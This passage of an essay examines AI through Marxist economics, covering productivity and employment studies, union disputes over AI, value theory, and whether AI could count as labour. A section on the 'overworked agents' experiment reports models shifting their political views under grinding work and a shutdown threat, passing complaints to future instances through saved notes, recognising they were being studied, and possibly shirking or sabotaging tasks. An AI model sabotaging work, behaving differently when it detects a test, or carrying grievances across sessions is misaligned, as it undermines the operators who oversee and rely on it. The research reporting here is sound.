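An employer can also use AI as a reason to demand more. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

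Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of that rise may have had causes other than AI, so the team compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with their colleagues' output in the same month. The team's main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team thinks these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

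The order itself changed little. Developers' output jumped by around 12% when they began using AI, then kept rising over the following months. They also worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, but longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain in output.

Colleagues had to check the added code, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. This intensified reviewers' work to some extent, as a Marxist would expect, but the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without comment. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI systems rose to 84%. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, though they warn that this is a coarse measure of quality.

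Marxists would want to know whether the extra output became extra surplus, but the study has no figures on wages, revenue or profit. It does show that some of the money went to another company, since the firm's monthly spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The firm also provided unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

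### Does AI take away skill?

Braverman's deskilling thesis implies that an AI assistant should reduce what employers need their workers to know. The best-known evidence against this comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond 2025). With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from using it.

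*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites the study as evidence that AI "can flatten the early learning curve". That benefits new agents but does not refute Braverman. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and spread their methods to everyone else. An employer whose novices perform almost as well as its veterans has less reason to pay for veterans, so the tool can weaken experts' bargaining position even as it increases novices' skill.

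Programming looks different, since ordinary, senior and staff engineers made similar gains at the company with the doubling target. He and colleagues also cite research which found that experienced developers remained much better than less experienced ones at evaluating and debugging AI-written code, that access to AI widened this gap, and that long reliance on AI eroded the skill. If this is right, AI makes experienced programmers more valuable for now, and employers will have trouble replacing them unless they keep training juniors.

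### Jobs for young workers

Employers may already be hiring fewer junior workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They report that in June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other jobs.

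The 19% is a shortfall relative to the comparison group, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. For every 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 890 at the end, compared with 1,100 if employment had kept pace. The difference of 210 is 19% of 1,100. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer people, not dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

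Nobody knows how much of the gap AI caused. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (NPR, published by OPB, 2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suspects remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire people who need training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work, and they say it has kept widening. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive rather than causal.

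Government records show something similar. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, according to *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026). Hiring dropped immediately, which is a little puzzling because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether AI had raised unemployment in this group. Using the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates its unemployment rate, they compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for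 one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. They did find some link between unemployment and occupations that people can do remotely, which fits Deming's explanation.

Both sets of results could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, although she has lost a good deal of choice. The losses may also fall on people whom a study of graduates leaves out. In exposed occupations, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found fewer workers under 30 and fewer without degrees, but more graduates. It also found higher unemployment among graduates who had last worked in those occupations, which suggests that more of them were moving in and out of jobs.

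*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey of managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners but also of experienced staff. The researchers then asked each manager to imagine needing more people for entry-level work. A random half read about routine tasks such as data maintenance, and the rest read about tasks that called for judgement. Managers who read about routine tasks were more willing to use AI instead of hiring someone. These are intentions, and real decisions will also depend on wages and software costs. The answers still bear on class power because these managers decide whom to hire. The researchers also see a problem for employers. Each firm saves money by not training juniors, but in ten years all of them may be short of people who can check what AI produces.

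None of the employment studies measures bargaining power directly. Weaker bargaining power should eventually lower pay, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of workers they employed and not base pay. So far the burden has fallen on people looking for work, while existing employees have kept their jobs and wages. This is a problem for the view that AI will unite workers against their employers, because job seekers and existing employees have different things to fear.

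### Strikes and contracts over AI

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and actors struck for 118. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI-generated text as literary or source material. This protected writers' fees, because rewriting a script pays less than writing a new one. Otherwise, a studio could have used AI to produce a poor first draft and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated, and could not force writers to use AI. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. Neither union stopped AI companies from training models on its members' work.

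The writers' and actors' unions had leverage because they had organised almost the whole industry, so studios could not easily find other writers and actors. It also helped that the AI of 2023 could not write a usable film script, and that a US court confirmed in August of that year that a work without a human author cannot have copyright, which studios need to sell what they make. The unions therefore settled the rules while the studios still had little to gain from breaking them. Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* describes how the 2026 contracts extended these rules. Studios must notify the writers' union when they license scripts to train publicly available commercial AI systems, and must bargain with the actors' union before they put a synthetic performer in a human role.

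Dockworkers had more direct leverage. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. These ports handle roughly half of America's container trade, and a day's delay affects thousands of firms outside the dispute. The union went back to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides had not yet settled the issue of automation. In January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun, they agreed to keep the ban on fully automated terminals and to guarantee jobs where employers brought in new equipment. Most of that equipment is cranes and gates rather than AI that writes text, but the dispute was also about who decides when a machine replaces a worker.

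The most important recent dispute is probably the New York nurses' strike of early 2026, although AI was only one of its issues. According to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *New York nurses win after 41 days of strike action!*, nearly 15,000 nurses walked out on 12 January, in the largest nurses' strike in the city's history. The last 4,200 held out for 41 days and won pay rises of more than 12% over three years, enforceable staffing standards and their first safeguards against AI. Hospitals cannot store up care, and state law requires licensed nurses, so a strike forces them to pay expensive replacements or turn patients away. They still need nurses even when a machine takes over some of the tasks.

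AI was more central to a dispute in Oakland, California, that October. City workers voted by 94.1% to authorise a strike, the Greek business site newmoney reports in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. They feared that AI would monitor them and misjudge their work, and demanded that nobody be dismissed or disciplined because of AI. The city agreed to retrain or transfer workers whose jobs automation threatened, rather than dismiss them, and the union postponed the strike. Oakland's workers have an advantage over data labellers in Nairobi because the city government cannot relocate.

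A smaller union, representing the 60 staff of CBS News's streaming service, won less. They walked out for one day and later ratified a contract that TheWrap describes in *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*. CBS must give notice of new AI systems and bargain over their effects, and staff may keep their names off work that AI produced. Anyone laid off because of AI receives one and a half times the normal severance pay. This makes replacing staff more expensive, but CBS still decides whether to do it and has an incentive to give another reason for the layoff.

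Most American workers have no such contract, because only about one in ten belongs to a union. The ten translators at the agency would struggle to win one even if they all joined. A client can send a manual to another agency the same afternoon, and few texts legally require a qualified translator. During a strike, the owner could quickly check the AI system's drafts himself and send them out. His customers might complain about the quality, and how much the strikers could win would depend largely on how long those customers put up with it.

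## Can a machine create value, and what does automation do to profit?

Suppose the agency's AI system improved until it needed no translators. The owner would save ten wages. But in Marx's theory only human labour adds new value, so if every firm in the economy replaced all its workers, profit would disappear. Marxists who expect automation to bring capitalism down usually rely on this argument.

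### Why Marx thought machines add no value

Marx divided the money a firm lays out into constant capital (c), which buys machines, materials and software, and variable capital (v), which buys labour power. He called constant capital constant because its value reappears in the product unchanged. If a server costs €6,000 and wears out after helping to translate six million words, it passes on a tenth of a cent to each word. A server that lasts twice as long passes on half as much per word, but the total is still €6,000. Variable capital grows because workers add more value than their labour power costs. For example, a translator who costs €180 a day adds €240.

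Critics have long called Marx's distinction between labour and machines arbitrary. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Cosmonaut, 2021), Ian Wright concedes that a horse pulling a cart works as hard as the person who loads it. Gil Schaeffer complained in a reply to Cosmonaut that Marx uses one accounting method for machines and another for labour. One could also calculate "surplus oil" or "surplus corn" instead of surplus labour, since any productive economy produces more of its basic goods than it uses up.

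Wright defends Marx by pointing to human inventiveness. People notice ways to get more from less and learn as they work, whereas a machine keeps doing the same thing. He accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI would therefore create value. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Marx never derived value from creativity. Einstein's theory of relativity transformed production, but on Ross's reading of Marx, only Einstein's paid work at the patent office contributed to anyone's profit.

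Ross argues from competition instead. If a robot makes goods worth more than the robot cost, other capitalists will buy the same robot, output will grow, and the price will fall until the goods are worth no more than the machine. Ross then imagines a robot that can also reproduce itself. It spends four hours of a ten-hour day on its own upkeep and reproduction and six hours making a widget. The robot costs nothing to produce, so competition drives the price of the widget to zero. A monopolist could keep the price up, but Ross thinks the monopolist would only be taking profit from competitors. At the translation agency, the price per word would fall from 7 cents to the one cent that software and materials cost.

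But the same reasoning seems to apply to workers. If a translator adds €240 and costs €180, rival agencies should bid for her until her wage reaches €240. Marx answered that machinery keeps putting people out of work, and that these unemployed workers, whom he called the industrial reserve army, hold wages down. This is a plausible claim about bargaining power, but it doesn't require the labour theory of value. Ross also overstates the effect of competition. Capitalists stop buying robots once they can earn as much elsewhere, which happens before the return reaches zero unless the return elsewhere is also zero. So the argument depends on what automation does to profit in the economy as a whole.

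### The falling rate of profit

Marx measured the rate of profit as s/(c + v), surplus value divided by all the capital laid out. Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

rate of profit = (s/v) / (c/v + 1).

The numerator, s/v, is the rate of exploitation, the ratio of the surplus workers produce to their wages. Marx called the ratio c/v the organic composition of capital, and automation raises it.

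Suppose a firm spends 60 on machines and materials and 40 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 40. Its rate of profit is 40/100, or 40%. After automation, it spends 95 on machines and materials and 5 on wages. If the rate of exploitation stays at 100%, the surplus falls to 5 and the rate of profit to 5%.

Employers can try to make up for this by paying less or demanding more work, but there is a limit. The remaining workers add only 10, 5 for their wages and 5 for the owner. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit could not exceed 10/95, or about 10.5%. Marx called the fall a tendency because he knew of other forces that could slow or reverse it, including foreign trade and cheaper machinery. Cheaper machinery matters a good deal for AI because the c in the formula measures what the computers cost, not how much they can do, so a data centre can become far more powerful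 while c stays the same.

The economist Branko Milanović applied the formula to AI in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin republished in July 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. Almost fully automated production has a very small v, so it yields very little surplus however hard employers drive the remaining workers. If the whole economy worked this way, the rate of profit would approach zero and capitalists would stop investing. Milanović notes that this conflicts with the general expectation that AI will raise profits, and he resolves the conflict by adding a second sector. Automation may increase demand for things that people do better, or that customers prefer a person to do, such as nursing, sport, cooking and really good teaching.

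In an invented example, the automated sector spends 95 on machines and 5 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 5. A care sector spends 20 on equipment and 80 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus of 80. Together they invest 200 and produce a surplus of 85, an average return of 42.5%. Marx held that competition evens out rates of profit, because capital leaves industries with low returns. Each sector would therefore end up with 42.5, and most of the AI companies' profit would come from surplus that care workers produced. Economists have argued for more than a century over whether Marx's way of converting values into prices is consistent, but Milanović relies only on the general idea.

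According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of a book on AI and Marxism, the philosopher George Caffentzis goes further and claims that a rise in organic composition in one sector always lowers it in another. He cites the growth of service jobs since the 1980s, but the formula doesn't guarantee this effect. Milanović makes the safer claim that it depends on demand for human work. That demand could still shrink if people who grow up with AI teachers and AI music stop caring whether a human did the work.

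Milanović adds that a fully automated economy would fail on mainstream assumptions too, because nobody would earn wages to buy its products. This is less certain than he suggests. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed that if workers spend all they earn, total profits in a simple economy equal what capitalists spend on investment and on themselves. Owners could therefore keep an automated economy going by selling machines and luxuries to one another. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued in the early 1900s that accumulation could continue even if almost no workers remained. In such an economy, people who owned nothing would depend on redistribution or on gaining a stake in automated production.

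### Okishio's objection

A capitalist buys a machine because he expects it to raise his profit. Marx thought that when all capitalists did this, they could lower the rate of profit for everyone. But in 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio published a theorem showing that the general rate of profit cannot fall if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices and the real wage stays the same.

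An economy with a single good is enough to show why. Suppose people use grain both as seed and as food. Producing one unit of grain takes *a* units of grain and *l* units of labour, and each unit of labour earns a real wage of *w* units of grain. The cost of one unit is then *a + wl*. The rate of profit *r* is whatever makes the cost plus profit equal to the unit produced:

1 = (1 + r)(a + wl).

With the old technique, the grain input *a*, the labour input *l* and the wage *w* are all 0.5. A unit costs 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the profit rate is 1/0.75 − 1, or 33%. A new technique uses more grain, 0.65, but only 0.1 of labour. At the old wage, a unit now costs 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70, so every farmer has a reason to switch. Once they have all switched, the profit rate is 43%.

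The new technique also lowers the labour value of a unit of grain from 1 to about 0.29. This value is the labour spent directly on the unit plus the labour already in the grain used up, which comes to *l*/(1 − *a*). An hourly wage of half a unit of grain used to contain half an hour's labour, so the rate of exploitation was 100%. It now contains only a seventh of an hour, so the rate has risen to 600%, which more than offsets the higher organic composition.

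| Case | Grain used (a) | Labour used (l) | Real wage (w) | Cost per unit | Rate of profit | Labour value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 33% | 1.00 |
| New technique, same real wage | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 43% | 0.29 |
| New technique, exploitation stays at 100% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.825 | 21% | 0.29 |
| No labour | 0.65 | 0 | none | 0.650 | 54% | 0 |

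If the rate of exploitation stays at 100%, the real wage must rise from 0.5 to 1.75, and profit falls to 21%, as Marx argued. But workers have then won most of the gains from automation. With the new technique, the real wage would have to more than double before profit fell below the original 33%. It seems odd to expect such large wage gains from AI if it also weakens workers' bargaining power, as many of the same Marxists predict.

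The last row is the most serious problem for the labour theory of value. When production takes no labour, the grain has no labour value and there is nobody to exploit, but a farmer who puts in 65 units still takes out 100. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that replacing the last worker would abolish profit. Okishio did not show that profit can never fall. It may fall because wages rise, buyers disappear, or an input such as land or electricity becomes so scarce that its owners take the gain as rent. None of these ordinary economic reasons requires labour to be the only source of value.

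### How defenders of the theory reply

Marxists have answered Okishio in several ways. One is to deny that real wages stay fixed, and historically they have risen a great deal. Rising wages make a fall in profit possible, but relying on them moves the explanation some way from Marx's towards Ricardo's. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* distinguishes Ricardo, who attributed falling profit to rising wages, from Marx, who traced it to automation itself.

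Andrew Kliman and other economists who favour a "temporal" reading of Marx object that Okishio values inputs and outputs at the same price, although innovation makes goods cheaper during production. Suppose grain costs €1 when the farmer buys his inputs and €0.90 when he sells the harvest. He spends €0.70 and receives €0.90, a return of 29% instead of 43%, which is lower than the 33% he started with. The arithmetic is right, but if the price then settles at €0.90, his next round of inputs costs €0.63 and his return goes back to 43%. The fall Kliman describes lasts only as long as prices keep dropping fast enough, so it depends on the pace of innovation and on what happens to the value of money.

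The reply most relevant to AI is probably Anwar Shaikh's. He argued in the 1970s that firms threatened by rivals choose the method with the lowest unit cost, even if it needs so much capital that their rate of profit falls. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year at €10. Its old method costs €8 a unit and needs €500 of capital, so it makes €200, a 40% rate of profit. A new method costs €7 a unit but needs €1,000 of capital, so it makes €300, a 30% rate of profit. An owner looking only at the rate of profit would reject the new method. But a rival who adopts it can cut the price to €7.50, and firms using the old method would then lose money. Critics answer that few capitalists would start such a price war if they could foresee its result.

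Companies building data centres may well be in this position, each more afraid of losing the market than of earning a poor return. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* finds that current AI investment has the features Marx associated with a falling rate of profit, including rising capital intensity, uncertain returns and dependence on outside finance to cover losses. The comparison is reasonable, but nineteenth-century railway investors also spent far ahead of revenue, and economists who reject Marx's theory can explain such booms as overconfidence.

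A Marxist can say that an economy without labour is no longer capitalism. Ross takes roughly this line when he says that his self-reproducing robot yields a surplus product but no surplus value. This use of the words is consistent, but it makes the end of capitalism a matter of definition, since the owners could still control production and live off its surplus. Ross's prediction that the price falls to zero also doesn't carry over to an economy without labour. A widget can become worthless compared with goods that still take labour, but in this economy there are no such goods to compare it with.

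### Could an AI be a worker?

Some Marxists have asked whether an advanced AI would count as variable capital (v) instead of constant capital (c). Caffentzis rejected the idea in a 1997 essay, *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, later included in collections of his work such as *En letras de sangre y fuego* (2020). The mathematician Alan Turing had shown that a simple machine can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules, and Caffentzis concluded that mental work is as open to mechanisation as physical work. He reasoned that if labour creates value and machines do not, the difference must lie in workers' ability to refuse, not in skills that no machine could match.

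Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff's *Inhuman Power* (2019) reopened the question of whether a machine can create value. Marx had written that even the worst architect differs from the best of bees, because the architect first constructs the building in his mind. He grouped working animals with machines, as constant capital. Dyer-Witheford told Brian Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that AI throws such "humanist assumptions" into doubt. The third chapter of *Inhuman Power* considers whether a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn to do almost any kind of work, could count as labour power.

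According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, the book argues that a machine could create value only under certain conditions. The book denies that today's specialised systems perform labour, however creative their output looks, because labour in Marx's sense can move from one task to another. It cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose moves in the board game Go startled human experts, as evidence that creativity is not what separates labour from the work of machines. Even an AGI that could do any job would not automatically create value. If a company bought it outright, it would still be a machine, though a very good one. To become a worker, the AGI would have to sell its labour power as a legal person, buy what it needed to keep running, and have interests opposed to those of its employer.

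Marxists disagree about which conditions an AI might have to meet to create value. Adaptability is the one that technology seems most likely to satisfy. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) stress that animals, unlike people, cannot do every kind of work, and they discuss a cloth-folding robot as a counterexample to the idea of a universal machine. Language models now write programs, translate manuals and work on mathematical problems, though these tasks differ from physical ones such as folding a shirt. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital’s Ecology*, dismisses as propaganda the claim that developers might reach AGI by making models larger. He may be right about the method, but any new model could undermine a theory of value that depended on this forecast.

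No current AI has the legal freedom to sell its labour. Ross treats this freedom as essential to producing surplus value and says that slaves, whatever their abilities, produced none. But Marx gives this view little support. In the original German of *Capital*, he wrote that once cotton exports became vital to the American South, the purpose of overworking slaves was to produce surplus value itself. If enslaved people could produce surplus value for a world market, then the fact that an AI is owned is not enough to rule it out as a source.

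A company could imitate the need for a wage in an AI fairly easily. An AI runs on electricity and computing time, which its owner supplies much as a farmer supplies hay to a horse. A company could instead give the system an account, charge it for every hour of computing and switch it off when the money ran out. The system would then have to find paid work to keep running. Unlike Marx's workers, who minded going hungry, it might not mind being switched off.

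Suppose such a system took over in the economy without human labour. Of the 0.65 units needed to produce one unit, 0.05 now goes to the AI as a wage instead of to its owner's electricity bill. Marx's accounts change completely, since there is again variable capital, labour value and perhaps exploitation, but the cost is still 0.65 and the rate of profit is still 54%. We therefore learn nothing about how much profit an employer will make by deciding whether its AI counts as a worker. The decision does matter for who could make claims against whom, and for people's place in the economy. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think an AGI workforce might leave humanity as "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital", a phrase Khreiche (2020) quotes in *Book Review*.

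### The experiment with overworked agents

Refusal and opposed interests are harder to engineer than a bank account, which is why an experiment from February 2026 attracted so much attention. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026) tested whether working conditions change the political opinions that AI agents express. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each time telling the model that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules.

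They tested every combination of four conditions. Half the agents did light work, which the manager accepted quickly with clear feedback. The other half did what the researchers called grinding work, in which the manager rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without saying what was wrong. Half had a respectful manager and half a curt one. Half were told that low performers might be "shut down and replaced". After the task, the agents learned how the team's credits had been shared out: equally, by performance, by coin flip, or in favour of a system operated by a human. They then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

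Grinding work shifted all three models' answers towards doubting the legitimacy of the existing system, with the largest effect on agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The average answers moved by only about 2% to 5% of the scale, a fraction of a point. The shift was larger relative to the usual spread of answers, reaching 0.6 standard deviations in Sonnet 4.5, which psychologists call a medium to large effect. Sonnet was also the only model in which grinding work noticeably increased support for labour unions, redistribution and the view that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

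The agents' shift came from repetitive, unexplained rejection, while pay and the manager's manner made no big difference. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* nonetheless described the agents as "mistreated" and said they had demanded collective bargaining rights. "Unionize" was among the words most typical of the tweets and opinion pieces that agents wrote after grinding work, though the researchers had asked for those pieces.

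Hall and colleagues also ran a smaller follow-up in which agents wrote notes for their future instances. The agents rarely mentioned politics in these notes but usually described their working conditions. New agents who read notes from the grinding condition gave more critical answers on average, even though their own work was light. This result matters in practice because developers already let agents save notes between tasks, but it is weaker evidence of a lasting attitude, since the new agents had simply read a complaint before they answered.

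The researchers suggest that the models were adopting the persona of someone in a bad job, and do not claim that the agents are conscious. A language model is trained on many complaints by people with pointless work and arbitrary managers, so it is likely to continue a conversation full of rejections with similar opinions. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they had identified the situation as a study. Imitation doesn't explain every result equally well, however. People write at least as much about unfair pay and rude bosses, which had little effect here. Perhaps five or six rejections had more effect because they took up more of the conversation than a brief message about credits.

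Workers have class consciousness in Marx's sense when they recognise that they share a position and an interest and act on it together, which takes more than a critical opinion. The agents' credits bought them nothing, and the agents had no fellow workers they could contact. The Wire, an Indian news site, makes the related point that Marxism can't be reduced to complaints about overwork. The objection that the agents learned their politics from human writing is weaker, because human workers also learn theirs from other people, and socialists have always printed newspapers for that reason.

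An experimenter could test the imitation account by showing the transcripts to a fresh model and asking how the worker in them would answer the survey. If the predictions shifted as much as the agents' own answers, there would be no need to assume that the agents had acquired attitudes of their own. Experiments could also test whether grinding work changes how agents do their jobs. Hall and colleagues think disaffected agents might shirk or sabotage tasks, but have not yet tested this.

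In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied what models do rather than what they say. They let 20 models choose between a task and a version twice as long, then made them do the one they chose. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues point out that training does not obviously explain the preference, because developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. They leave open whether the models feel anything. Caffentzis would probably be unimpressed, because the models could take the shorter task only when the researchers offered it and could not turn down both.

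## What power would workers have if AI could do their jobs?

Marx's account of class struggle depends on owners needing workers. A strike works because it stops output, and the owner loses money every day until he settles. If AI systems and robots kept output going, he could wait out the strike. Writers inside and outside Marxism conclude that workers would lose more than wages, because the threat of strikes helped to win the vote, the welfare state and the right to organise, and may still protect those gains.

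Workers could lose this leverage long before they lose their jobs. At 7 cents a word, the agency's owner keeps €60 of the €280 that each translator brings in a day, so a strike costs him €60 a day per translator. If he can fill a tenth of a striking translator's orders with the AI system alone, he makes €24 on them after materials and pays no wage, so the strike costs him only €36. If he can fill a fifth, it costs him €12, and at a quarter it costs him nothing. Beyond that, he has no reason to take her back at the old wage. These figures leave out any customers who never return, whose loss would make a strike more expensive for him.

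That part of the argument is little more than arithmetic. The rest depends on four empirical premises.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Workers' power rests mainly on their ability to stop output | Good for disputes over pay, weaker for politics |
| AI and robots will do nearly all jobs well and cheaply enough to replace strikers | A forecast, already plausible for some office work but not for most physical work |
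| The threat of strikes and unrest won political and social rights | True in some countries and for some rights |
| Those rights will weaken once the threat is gone | Almost untested, with oil states as the nearest case |

The historical evidence for the third premise is mixed. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote, and within a week parliament gave it to all men over 25, though richer and better educated men got extra votes. A second strike in 1902, for equal votes, failed. Women in New Zealand also won the vote in 1893, through petitions.

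### Reserve army or surplus population?

Marx's industrial reserve army of unemployed workers is useful to capital because employers can hire from it in a boom and dismiss people back into it in a slump. Marx also included in this army country people ready to move to the towns and workers with only irregular jobs. He noted that trade unions tried to organise the employed and unemployed together, which made sense because an employer might need any of them the next year.

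*Inhuman Power*, by Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors, describes a population that employers may never need again. Dyer-Witheford told Justie that AI could reverse what Marx called primitive accumulation, the process that drove peasants off the land and into wage work. Capital would slowly push workers aside and eventually discard them. In a 2019 interview with DigiLabour, he expected a "slow tsunami" of job losses that would rise and fall with the business cycle, not a sudden end of work.

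AI has so far reduced junior hiring more than employment as a whole. But Dyer-Witheford worries less about joblessness than about "a labor force without force", people who still have jobs but could stop working without much effect. Unemployment statistics would not measure this loss of power. A better test would be whether strikes in the industries that use AI most win less than strikes of the same size and length used to.

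### Similar arguments from outside Marxism

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes from AI safety research and hardly mentions class. It argues that institutions serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. As AI takes over these roles, companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and the winners spend their profits on influencing law and opinion. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. The loss of union leverage is only one of the paper's examples. Kulveit and colleagues think company owners might lose control too, once AI systems make most decisions about investment and hiring faster than anyone can follow.

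Their argument assumes that machines will outperform people in almost every role, including policing, and that competition will defeat anyone who refuses to use them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they treat society as passive. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect.

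The Swing Riots support his case more than he acknowledges. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines were not used as widely after the riots as before. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of the 1832 reform of parliament. But farmers still needed the labourers at harvest time, and the government needed human soldiers to suppress the riots. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to stop unrest before it spreads. If they are right, resistance would have to succeed before governments had such systems.

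Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a fiscal version of the argument in 2025 and called it the intelligence curse. They took the name from the resource curse, economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. A government funded by a few AI companies would have less reason to build them, and the companies themselves would have no reason to train staff.

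Butterick, a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies who is not a Marxist, thinks citizens who lose economic relevance will lose political relevance too. *Extinction-level capitalism* notes that the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes in 2023 and another 36% from payroll taxes, both of which depend heavily on people having jobs. Butterick's argument assumes that governments look after people only when it pays or when they are afraid of them. The obvious reply is that voters can claim the revenue from AI for themselves, as Norwegians did with oil.

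Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating unless high taxes, wars or reckless heirs break it up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to operate them. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as owners accumulated more equipment, its returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can operate machines, this check on concentration stops. Capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would approach 100%, and the families who saved most and invested best would keep pulling ahead.

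This scenario assumes that no important work remains that only people can do. The economist Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that it also combines several other questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital.

People may, however, always want some things from other people, such as a live concert. Trammell tests this idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

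satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction, but each extra unit is worth less than the last. If prices reflect the value of one more unit and L stays at 1, people spend 12% of their money on human-made goods when K is 2, 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10. By then, machine-made goods are so plentiful that hardly anyone will pay for more, and nearly all income goes to human performers.

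Trammell does not expect this to happen. Land and other things that take no labour may stay scarce too, and some people might spend without limit on living longer. A concert also takes up an evening that the listener could spend on far better machine-made entertainment. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of America's GDP. Even if Trammell is wrong and labour's share stays high, performers would have an income but little of the leverage that strikers had, because a musicians' strike does not cut off food or electricity.

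Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be practically the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. Imposing such a tax would take political power. Zevin, in *A Proudhon for Postmoderns*, recalls the left's complaint that Piketty left mass workers' parties and trade unions out of his explanation of the more equal societies of the mid-twentieth century. If those organisations helped to bring in high taxes on wealth, a tax on AI capital would need similar support just when workers had the least leverage.

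### Who owns the machines?

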